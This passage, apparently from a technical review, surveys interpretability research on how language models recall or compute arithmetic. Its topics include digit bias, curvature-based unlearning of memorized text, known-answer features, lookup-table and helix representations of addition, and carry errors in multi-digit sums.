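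They then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favored the digit 1, in four models and on four tasks. The models wrote fewer 1s, and some wrong answers became right. For example, one model changed its solution to 366k = 5856 from 161 to the correct answer, 16. Shao and colleagues present this as evidence that the bias causes errors, but accuracy changed very little, by between −1.42 and +1.34 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, the intervention corrected 5.05% of the answers on linear equations, but accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, so about 4.4% of the answers must have gone from right to wrong. Almost any disturbance of a network fixes some answers and breaks others. Their better evidence is that most of the corrected answers had originally contained a wrong small digit.

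The researchers do not claim to have shown that the training text caused the bias. Showing this would require training models on different text. Their models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger ones may differ.

This bias is closer to a default that affects the output when the network's computation leaves several digits with similar scores. It is not recall, because the model has not stored "1" as the answer to anything. The bias also weakens the frequency test, because a model that computes every answer can still do better when the right answer contains common digits.

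### Removing the weights used for memorized text

Another approach is to damage a model's ability to recite text and see which other abilities suffer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and its curvature describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights change in a given direction. A direction that many kinds of text rely on has high curvature on average. A direction that matters only for reciting one passage may have high curvature for that passage, but its average is low because nearly all other text is unaffected.

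They estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens. Each weight matrix $W$ can be written as a sum of simple components,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top},$$

where $v_j$ is a pattern in the matrix's input and $u_i$ is a pattern in its output. The estimated curvature of a component is $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Here $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs in the data, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the loss responds to the output pattern. Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the highest curvature until they accounted for 60% of the total, and removed the rest. They did this only in the MLPs of three layers.

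The original model could recite nearly all of a set of memorized passages from its training text. After the edit, it could recite 3.4% of them word for word. The effect on other tasks varied a lot:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
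| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Editing the model impaired arithmetic more than factual recall. In one word problem, three towns had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original, including the correct products 4 × 20 and 2 × 80, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy on word problems. Merullo and colleagues also tried an earlier method for removing memorized text. It made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text than their own edit did, but the model kept about 90% of its accuracy on the same problems, compared with 66% after their edit.

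The result could mean that the model had memorized its arithmetic, which Merullo and colleagues consider possible for a model of this size. They also point out that precise calculation may need specialized weights that little other text uses. Such weights would have low average curvature even if they carried out a sound method. The edit removes whatever is useful only for a narrow range of text, which could include both stored sums and a mechanism for adding.

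The counting results support the specialized-weights explanation, at least in part. Accuracy fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on a test that asks how many objects of a given kind a list contains, and a model probably could not have memorized the answers for arbitrary lists. Stored facts could still play a role, because counting these objects involves adding small numbers. Accuracy on date questions fell only from 62.8% to 59.6%, so either these questions require less exact arithmetic or the model uses other weights to answer them.

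The edit also affected rare facts much more than common ones. Accuracy on the largest cities of countries changed by only a few points, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value. A model that still gets a calculation right after the edit could therefore be recalling the answer, if the answer is common enough.

### When a familiar name triggers an answer

A model also has to determine whether it has an answer to recall. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this when asked which sport a person plays. It answered basketball for Michael Jordan, but said it could not find a record of Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognize.

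Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks the model something. When the model recognizes the subject, "known answer" features become active and suppress the "can't answer" features. To test this, they switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed these features for Michael Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

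The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named a famous paper in the field that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who belongs to their group.

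These experiments show only part of the mechanism. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Michael Jordan.

A familiar number or date might have the same effect, but this is conjecture. The date 14 July 1789 appears many times in training data, in texts about the storming of the Bastille. If someone asks what weekday it was, the date's familiarity might suppress the "can't answer" features even if the model never learned the weekday, and the model would then name one anyway. But these features may play no role in such questions. Every date has a weekday and every sum has an answer, so training may have done little to teach the model to decline.

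### Is 7 × 8 recalled or computed?

Language models probably recall the answer to 7 × 8. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers, in features that respond to particular pairs of digits. The multiplication table for one-digit numbers is no larger, and it appears in many textbooks. But this is an extrapolation from addition, and the tests from the start of this section don't help much to check it, because all one-digit products are so common that frequency hardly distinguishes them, and changing the problem to 7 × 18, for example, takes it out of the table.

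Rewording the question is a more useful test. A model that has memorized only the string "7 × 8 = 56" might fail when asked how many chairs are in seven rows of eight, while one that has stored the answer in a table indexed by the two digits should answer both questions correctly. Wrong answers could also help, since 54 or 63 belongs to a neighboring entry in the table and suggests faulty recall, whereas 57 suggests a slip in a calculation. But capable models rarely get 7 × 8 wrong, so there are few such errors to study.

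### The weekday of a famous date

The weekday of a date is easier to test, because some famous dates often appear with their weekday and others don't. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind, but it could use dates like these:

| Date | Weekday | In training text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 1969 | Sunday | Famous, often with the weekday |
| 14 July 1789 | Tuesday | Famous, seldom with the weekday |
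| 23 July 1789 | Thursday | Obscure |

The last two dates are in the same month, so their weekdays are about equally hard to work out. A model that relies on recall should do well only on dates like the first. A model that computes weekdays should do about equally well on the second and third kinds. If a model confidently gives wrong weekdays for the second kind but expresses uncertainty about the third, that would support the conjecture about familiar dates. The test would need dozens of dates of each kind, because a guess is right one time in seven.

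Dates close to the Moon landing on 20 July 1969, such as 23 July 1969, would be poor examples of obscure dates. A model could recall that the landing was on a Sunday and count forward three days to Wednesday, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it had memorized the weekday of 23 July or that it had a general method for finding weekdays.

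## How a model adds two numbers without writing steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to combine recall with calculation when it adds two-digit numbers. Lindsey et al. and Ameisen et al. traced how it adds 36 and 59, and found that it looks up 6+9 in a memorized table of one-digit sums, separately estimates the size of the answer, and combines the two results to get 95.

### The graph for 36+59

To find out what each feature does, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature that responds to sums near 92 shows up as a diagonal band, and one that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 shows up as regularly spaced dots.

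The attribution graph for 36+59 has two main pathways:

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an input | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combine the inputs | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Features near the end of the network combine "near 92" with "ends in 5" to produce 95. Ameisen and colleagues also identify a third, moderately precise pathway that helps determine the size of the answer. The labels in the middle column don't add up exactly because each is a researcher's approximate description of a range of numbers.

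It may seem that the network could go straight from the two inputs to a property of their sum, without the middle row. Ameisen and colleagues show why a single feature can't do this. A feature adds up the contributions of its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. For two numbers $a$ and $b$, the total has the form

$$f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c.$$

Suppose that a feature should be active whenever the sum is 5, which includes 1+4 and 2+3. The problems 1+3 and 2+4 contain the same contributions in different pairs, so

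$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, so the feature will also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, and features for particular pairs, such as "_6 + _9", provide it. Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup table features. Later features can then group all the pairs whose sum ends in 5.

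To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of features at a time and recorded the answer. Suppressing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit pathway but left the rough estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9+9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6+6 ends in 2, so the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" features spread the likely answers over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the rough-size features of the inputs weakened the estimate without affecting the last-digit pathway, which is good evidence that the two pathways are largely separate on this problem.

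Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they mostly published the successes. Addition is one of the better-supported examples because a small 18-layer research model had the same structure, and the connections between features followed the same pattern across two-digit sums in general.

### When a rough estimate is good enough

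Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be closer to 95 than to 85 or 105:

| Estimate | Distance from 85 | Distance from 95 | Distance from 105 | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 7 | 3 | 13 | 95 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 15 | Tie |
| 88 | 3 | 7 | 17 | 85 |
| 99 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 95 |

In general, if the last digit is right, the method works whenever the estimate $e$ is less than 5 away from the true sum $s$:

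$$|e - s| < 5.$$

Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten does not meet this condition, because 40+60=100 is exactly halfway between 95 and 105. If a model represents each number to within 2, its estimate of the sum is off by at most 4, so the method always works.

The two pathways should also cause different errors. A bad estimate leads to an answer such as 85, which is wrong by a multiple of 10. A mistake in the last digit leads to an answer such as 94 or 97.

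The account has no separate step for carrying the 1 from 6+9. The rough estimate is already in the nineties because it uses the size of the full numbers, whereas adding only the tens digits, 3+5, would give 8 tens.

Choosing the nearest number is a simplification, because the features raise or lower the scores of many possible answers at once. If the estimate were about midway between 85 and 95, the two would have similar scores, and a small disturbance could change the answer. The simple version also doesn't explain the intervention that produced 98. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 8, the nearest candidate is 88. Either the estimate was higher than its label, or other features directly raised the scores of answers starting with 9. The second explanation is plausible, since Ameisen and colleagues also found features for sums that start with particular digits.

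### The same feature in a journal citation

The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in text that contains no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement period ended. The period started at minute 6 and ended at minute 45, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number. Volume 36 came out in 1995, and the last two digits are again the sum 36+59. The graph for this prediction contained five features from the simple arithmetic problems, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

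The model probably calculated at least the last digit of the year, although it could have recalled the year from repeated references to the paper in training text. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with the one for "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Replacing an addition feature should not change a year that the model recalls as a whole.

The model can also use a sum without writing it out. In a line of code that required the value of (4+5)×3, the features for 4+5 pushed the model toward answering 9. Other features detected that the expression continued, and the model used the 9 as an input to the multiplication and correctly answered 27.

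Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model recognizes that a volume number calls for addition. They found these examples by looking for text in which the feature was active, so the examples show that the model can reuse an addition feature in tables, citations and code, but not how often it does so or whether it has other features for sums that appear in words.

### Many neurons with simple rules

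Before the work on Haiku, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found a similar mixture of rough and exact rules in individual neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The problems used all four basic operations on numbers up to 300, and every answer fitted into one token. Their running example was 226 − 68 = 158.

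The researchers first located the components that matter for arithmetic. While the model worked on 226−68, they replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as 21+17. If this made the correct answer, 158, less likely or the other problem's answer, 38, more likely, the component was important. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) copied the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign, and MLPs in the second half of the network used them to compute an answer.

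Nikankin and colleagues then fixed everything outside this circuit at its average activity. The circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. The circuit included all the MLPs and left out only attention heads, so this figure is less informative than the finding that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the second half of the network. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

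Most of these neurons follow a rule that people can recognize. One neuron in layer 24 becomes active in subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, to a particular remainder, to a pattern of digits, or to two equal numbers. None of these rules is enough to find the answer, but a few of them together can be. The following combination is made up, but its rules are of the kinds that Nikankin and colleagues found:

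| Rule | Answers that satisfy all rules so far |
|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| The result is even | 16 numbers |
| The result leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 | 158, 168, 178 |
| The result is between 110 and 160 | 158 |

Each rule in the model slightly raises the scores of some numbers without eliminating any, so a missing or mistaken rule doesn't necessarily change the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

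An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. This probably overstates how well the rules describe them, because a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with one of many possible rules. Experiments that switched neurons off provide stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. Accuracy fell much further when neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem were switched off. In Pythia, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons had a much smaller effect.

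The account is less successful at explaining errors. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of applicable rules did not cause the errors. On those problems, the neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost, but such a small average difference is of little use for predicting which problems the model will get wrong.

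They also examined Pythia at several points in training. The heuristics appeared early and developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced a different method. Ameisen and colleagues later found matching features in Haiku, so the pattern is not limited to older models or to studies of single neurons.

### Waves with different periods

Numbers that satisfy a rule such as "the sum is even" or "the sum ends in 8" occur at regular intervals along the number line, so waves are a natural way to describe such rules. A wave with period 2 can favor all even numbers, one with period 10 can favor 98, 108 and 118, and one with a period of several hundred favors a broad region of nearby numbers.

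In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for such waves in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in words, until it solved 99.74% of new problems. One question was "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108.

Converting the residual stream after each layer into scores for possible answers shows how the result develops. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's highest-scoring answer was often within 10 of the correct one but rarely exact. Later layers made it exact. For 15+93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and layer 45 raised the scores of numbers ending in 8.

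Zhou and colleagues then used Fourier analysis to write the scores as a sum of waves. Waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, along with some much longer ones. For 15+93, the five strongest waves in the final scores were enough to make 108 the highest point. Waves with short periods distinguish 108 from its neighbors but not from 98 or 118. Waves with long periods raise the scores around 108 but are too flat to pick out a single number.

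To test whether the model uses these waves, the researchers removed some of them from the outputs of its layers. Accuracy did not fall when they removed the short-period waves from the MLPs or the long-period waves from attention. They conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly works out properties such as its last digit. This division isn't strict, since the layer that favored even numbers in the example was an MLP.

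Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of the network from scratch on addition alone. It developed only the long-period waves and was less accurate, but it reached perfect accuracy when they gave it the token representations of a model already trained on text. The short-period waves seem to come from learning how numbers appear in text.

GPT-2-XL dates from 2019, and its extra training on addition could have changed how it adds. Zhou and colleagues also report the same waves in models without such training. Researchers studying Fourier features have since turned to those models and described more specifically how they add.

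### Numbers on a helix

A helix is the shape of a coiled spring, which goes round in a circle while moving steadily in one direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models store numbers on a helix with several circles and add them by rotation. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them, respectively.

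The formula for the residual stream at a number $a$ is

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

with periods $T = 2, 5, 10$ and $100$. The first entry of $B(a)$ is the number itself and gives the steady movement. Each pair of a cosine and a sine gives a position on one circle. The matrix $C$, which the researchers fit to the model's activity, turns these nine values into the long list of numbers in the residual stream.

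On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is a tenth of a turn, or 36°. Numbers with the same last digit are therefore at the same angle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, as on a clock face, and each full turn of 360° drops out. For 36+59, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
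| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

The circle with period 100 alone would be enough to find 95 if the angles were exact. But neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10, so a little noise would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The numbers 95 and 195 are in the same place on all four circles, so the model also needs the steady part of the helix to tell them apart.

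A simple calculation shows which mistakes are most likely. Suppose that each circle gives a candidate $n$ a score equal to the cosine of its angular distance from the correct answer, and that all four count equally:

$$\mathrm{score}(n) = \sum_{T} \cos\frac{2\pi (n-95)}{T}.$$

The correct answer, 95, scores 4. The scores for 94 and 96 are about 1.1, but those for 85 and 105 are about 3.8, because both numbers match 95 on three of the four circles. This agrees with the account of 36+59 in Haiku, where a poor estimate leads to an answer that is off by 10. A real model may not weight the circles equally. In GPT-J, the parts of the helix with longer periods are larger, which could make it easier for the model to tell 85 from 95.

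#### Evidence that models use the helix

A formula with nine terms can fit many patterns by chance, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it with interventions. They gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the residual stream at that number with the helix for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 rise from inserting the actual activity. A standard statistical summary of the activity raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

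The helix worked even better for subtracting 23, producing about 95% of the full effect. For multiplying by 1.5, it produced only about 66% and did worse than the statistical summary. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore think models may also represent numbers in other ways for other tasks.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the addition seems to go through four stages:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at the number's own position.
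2. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings both helices to the last position in the prompt.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn the helix for the sum into scores for possible answers.

The researchers tested this at the level of neurons. GPT-J could solve 80% of the problems using about 1% of its neurons, with the rest fixed at their average activity. When they replaced these neurons' inputs with values calculated from waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

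The biggest gap is in the third stage. Adding two angles requires a rule such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

in which quantities from the two numbers multiply each other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs carry out something like this but could not isolate the calculation. They had evidence for a helix before the addition and a helix after it, and for which layers lie between the two, but not for the rotation itself.

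The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. This is a problem for the account because Llama was by far the most accurate of the three. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's different type of MLP may be responsible, and that rotation may be only one of several methods a model combines.

### One circuit for each digit

People who add on paper treat each column separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that models do something similar, even when a three-digit number is a single token. The study tested addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B and 70B and in OLMo 2 7B. In the main experiments, all numbers and answers had three digits and no problem required a carry.

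To find the neurons for the units digit, they looked for neurons whose activity depended on which two units digits the model had to add. For example, 157+431 and 767+211 both contain 7+1 in the units column, so a neuron for that column should respond similarly to both. They did the same for the tens and hundreds digits.

The intervention then moved the activity of one such circuit from one problem to another. The answer to 347+231 is 578, and the answer to 261+512 is 773. With the units circuit from the second problem, the model answered the first with 573, so only the last digit changed. The table gives the share of 200 addition problems on which the model switched to exactly the intended mixture of digits:

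| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

For subtraction, the rates ranged from 7.5% for the tens in Llama 3 70B to 64% for the units in OLMo. Each rate is for the selection threshold that worked best for that circuit. The effects were specific, because mixtures with the wrong digits usually gained much less probability than the intended mixture. But the intervention often failed to change the answer, especially in the largest model, so the circuits that Baeumel and colleagues identified account for only part of the calculation.

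The circuits were also large. In Llama 3 8B, they together included an average of about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer. Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%, but they selected neurons with a large effect on the answer. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons whose activity varied with a pair of digits, and such neurons may contribute little to the answer.

Google's Gemma 2 9B gives every digit its own token, so its first step is to produce only the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues found that it has a large circuit for the hundreds digit, a circuit for the tens digit that mostly fades after a few layers, and no circuit for the units digit. How a model splits numbers into tokens therefore affects what it has to calculate in a single forward pass, so an account of addition in Llama may not apply to Gemma.

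### Do the accounts conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from describing the same calculation at different levels. A neuron that reads the helix's period-10 circle can be active when the sum ends in 5 and inactive for most other sums. This is a heuristic of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe at the level of neurons, and a reading from the helix at the level of representations. A neuron that responds to a range of sums could be reading the parts of the helix that change slowly as the number increases. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models as Nikankin and colleagues, so both groups may well have examined many of the same neurons.

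Ameisen and colleagues similarly connect some of the features they found in Haiku to the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe with waves, because both respond to the same patterns of numbers. Haiku's lookup table features could also help fill the gap in the helix account. A lookup table can combine two last digits without multiplying cosines, so a network could get from the helices for two numbers to the helix for their sum by looking up many small results. This remains a guess, because the lookup features come from Haiku and the most detailed evidence for the helix comes from GPT-J.

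Findings about the order of events within the network also agree quite well. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that one attention head in layer 15 copies the second number to the equals sign and another in layer 16 copies the first. Baeumel and colleagues used a different method and found that the numbers arrive in the same two layers. The information copied from each number's position concerns only that number, so the network doesn't begin to add until both numbers have reached the equals sign, about halfway through the layers. A probe can read the answer there from layer 16 onward in Llama 3 8B and from layer 17 onward in GPT-J. In GPT-J, layer 17 is just before the end of the stage in which Kantamneni and Tegmark think the MLPs build the helix for the sum.

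Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are parts of digit circuits. Their units circuit included a neuron that responds to even results, and their hundreds circuit included one that responds to results from 900 to 999. They examined only the highest-ranking neurons and describe this analysis as preliminary. If their suggestion is right, it would explain why separate rules can produce such accurate answers, since rules about the same digit would form an organized group.

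#### Differences that remain

The accounts differ more clearly about the tens digit. In Haiku, a rough estimate of the whole sum seems to help determine this digit, whereas Baeumel and colleagues describe a separate circuit that adds the tens digits. The two accounts make similar predictions when there is no carry. Most of Baeumel and colleagues' experiments use sums without a carry, but 36+59 has one.

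One of their additional tests helps separate the two explanations. They took problems such as 347+231=578 and inserted the units circuit from a problem whose answer ended in 2 and required a carry. If the model chose the number ending in 2 that was closest to a rough estimate of 578, it should have favored 582. Instead, 572, which kept the original tens digit, gained more probability. This supports separate digit circuits in Llama, but it doesn't show that Haiku works the same way. Haiku's answer of 98 after the loss of "ends in 6" suggests that it may use both a rough estimate and features for leading digits.

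The role of attention is also unclear. Zhou and colleagues attribute the last digit mainly to attention, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark and Nikankin and colleagues find that MLPs do most of the calculation. One possible explanation is that the extra training on addition changed GPT-2-XL. Another is that attention passes on results that MLPs have already produced. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found five attention heads, mostly in layers 24 to 26, that take the helix for the sum from earlier MLPs and add it to the scores. Someone who analysed only the scores would attribute the sum to attention, even though MLPs had produced it.

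A helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 is a good approximation of how models represent numbers, but it leaves out some features that influence the answer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that features for numbers starting with 9 or 95 have no simple description in terms of waves.

#### Heuristics or an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use neither a robust algorithm nor simple memorization, while Kantamneni and Tegmark call the rotation of helices an algorithm. Both descriptions are defensible, because a procedure can have well-defined stages and still consist of many imperfect parts. Rotation would give the right answer to every problem in its range if the angles were exact, but in a real network the angles are noisy and the neurons that read them respond imperfectly.

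The disagreement would matter more in practice for longer numbers. The method people learn at school works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same step for every column. The four circles determine only the last two digits, and a lookup feature for "_6 + _9" can supply only a last digit. A model could have similar circuits for other positions, as Baeumel and colleagues found for three digits, but this isn't the same as having one procedure it can repeat. None of these experiments used sums long enough to distinguish the two.

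They are also better evidence about correct answers than about errors. Nikankin and colleagues searched for circuits using only problems the models solved, and Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened only on such problems. This reduces noise, but it means the circuits describe what happens when a model adds correctly. When a model gets a sum wrong, the same circuits may be giving the wrong digit too much support, or another part of the network may be interfering with them.

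## Why carries go wrong, and when the right digit is present but not said

Small language models' addition mistakes cluster around carries. Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, gets about 1% of three-digit sums wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found that 3,328 of the model's 3,329 wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, while only 16% had the wrong units digit. The model writes the hundreds digit first, so it has to anticipate any carry.

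### Looking one column ahead

In 147+255, the units column carries 1 into the tens, which raises the tens from 9 to 10 and carries 1 into the hundreds, giving 402. A model that writes one digit per token has to choose between 3 and 4 for the first digit, and the right choice depends on the units column, two places away.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models look only one column ahead. For two numbers, this is usually enough:

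| Sum of the tens digits | Carry into the hundreds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 0 | 236+125=361 |
| 9 | Depends on the units | 256+142=398, 147+255=402 |
| 10 or more | 1 | 252+163=415 |

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both give each digit its own token, were tested on 100 sums of each type. The models got the first digit right at least 99% of the time when the tens digits alone determined the carry. When the tens digits added up to 9, accuracy fell to 77% and 81% on sums with a carry from the units, and to 71% and 86% on sums without one.

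Probes gave similar results. While the models were producing the hundreds digit, probes identified the answer's units digit with less than 24% accuracy at every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. The probes were much more accurate on the tens digit.

Llama 3 8B avoids this problem on three-digit sums because it writes the whole answer as one token. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit numbers, whose sum takes two tokens. In 111,382+111,634=223,016, the first token is 223, and its last digit depends on a carry that starts in the tens column. Llama's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply. Larger tokens seem only to move the weak point to the boundary between tokens.

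#### Does the model guess?

In the formal version of the account, a model that can't determine the carry from the next column picks one of the two possible values at random. When adding two numbers, this happens if the digits in the next column add up to 9. Random digits do so one time in ten, so guessing would make the first digit right 95% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4%, which is close to what they observed, but they treat the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With one solved example in the prompt, Mistral reached 97.5% and Gemma 98.0%. Both models also did clearly better than 50% on the sums where they would supposedly have to guess, so they probably rely mostly on the next column but use some information from further right.

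Carries are harder to predict when there are more numbers to add. With four numbers, the units can carry up to 3 into the tens, so the tens digits alone don't determine the carry into the hundreds when their sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186+261+198+256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. It is 3, because the units add up to 21 and carry 2, which brings the tens to 30.

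Accuracy on whole answers, without a solved example in the prompt, falls quickly:

| Addends | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.4% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 64.9% | 66.4% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 37.6% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 20.4% | 15.1% | 25.9% |

Carries can't explain all of this decline. No carry enters the units column, but with four addends Mistral got the units digit right only 64% of the time and Gemma 58%. Adding four digits in one forward pass seems difficult in itself for these models. Baeumel and colleagues did not test larger models, which might look further ahead.

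### Carry potential

Predicting a carry doesn't have to be a matter of seeing or not seeing a column. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model makes a continuous estimate of everything to the right of a column and then rounds it down to a whole carry. They call the exact value of this quantity the carry potential:

$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j},$$

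where $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right of column $p$. The correct carry is $\Phi_p$ rounded down.

Take 123+392+136. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the hundreds column receives

$$\Phi = \frac{14}{10} + \frac{11}{100} = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51.$$

Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry makes the first digit 6. The full sum is 651. Adding what is left after removing the hundreds, 23+92+36=151, and dividing by 100 gives the same potential, 1.51.

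If the model's estimate is slightly off, the carry will usually still be right, because anything from 1 up to 2 rounds down to 1. The danger is near whole numbers. Wen and colleagues assume that the estimate equals the true potential plus random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\delta$ be the part of the potential after the decimal point. The chance of a wrong carry is then

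$$P(\text{error} \mid \Phi) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term is the chance that the estimate falls below the whole number beneath it, so that the model drops a carry. The second is the chance that the estimate reaches the next whole number, which adds a carry that should not be there.

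With $\sigma = 0.05$, a potential of 0.98 is 0.02 below the threshold, or 0.4 standard deviations. Noise pushes it over the threshold about 34% of the time, and the first term is practically zero. At a potential of 1.5, the thresholds on both sides are ten standard deviations away, so errors almost never happen.

#### How well the formula fits

Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights that writes one digit per token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to answer without any working. Errors were most common near whole-number potentials and least common halfway between them. The formula accounted for about 80% of the variation in the error rate ($R^2 = 0.80$), with an estimated noise of 0.05. At one middle position, the digit was off by exactly one in about 93% of the errors they classified.

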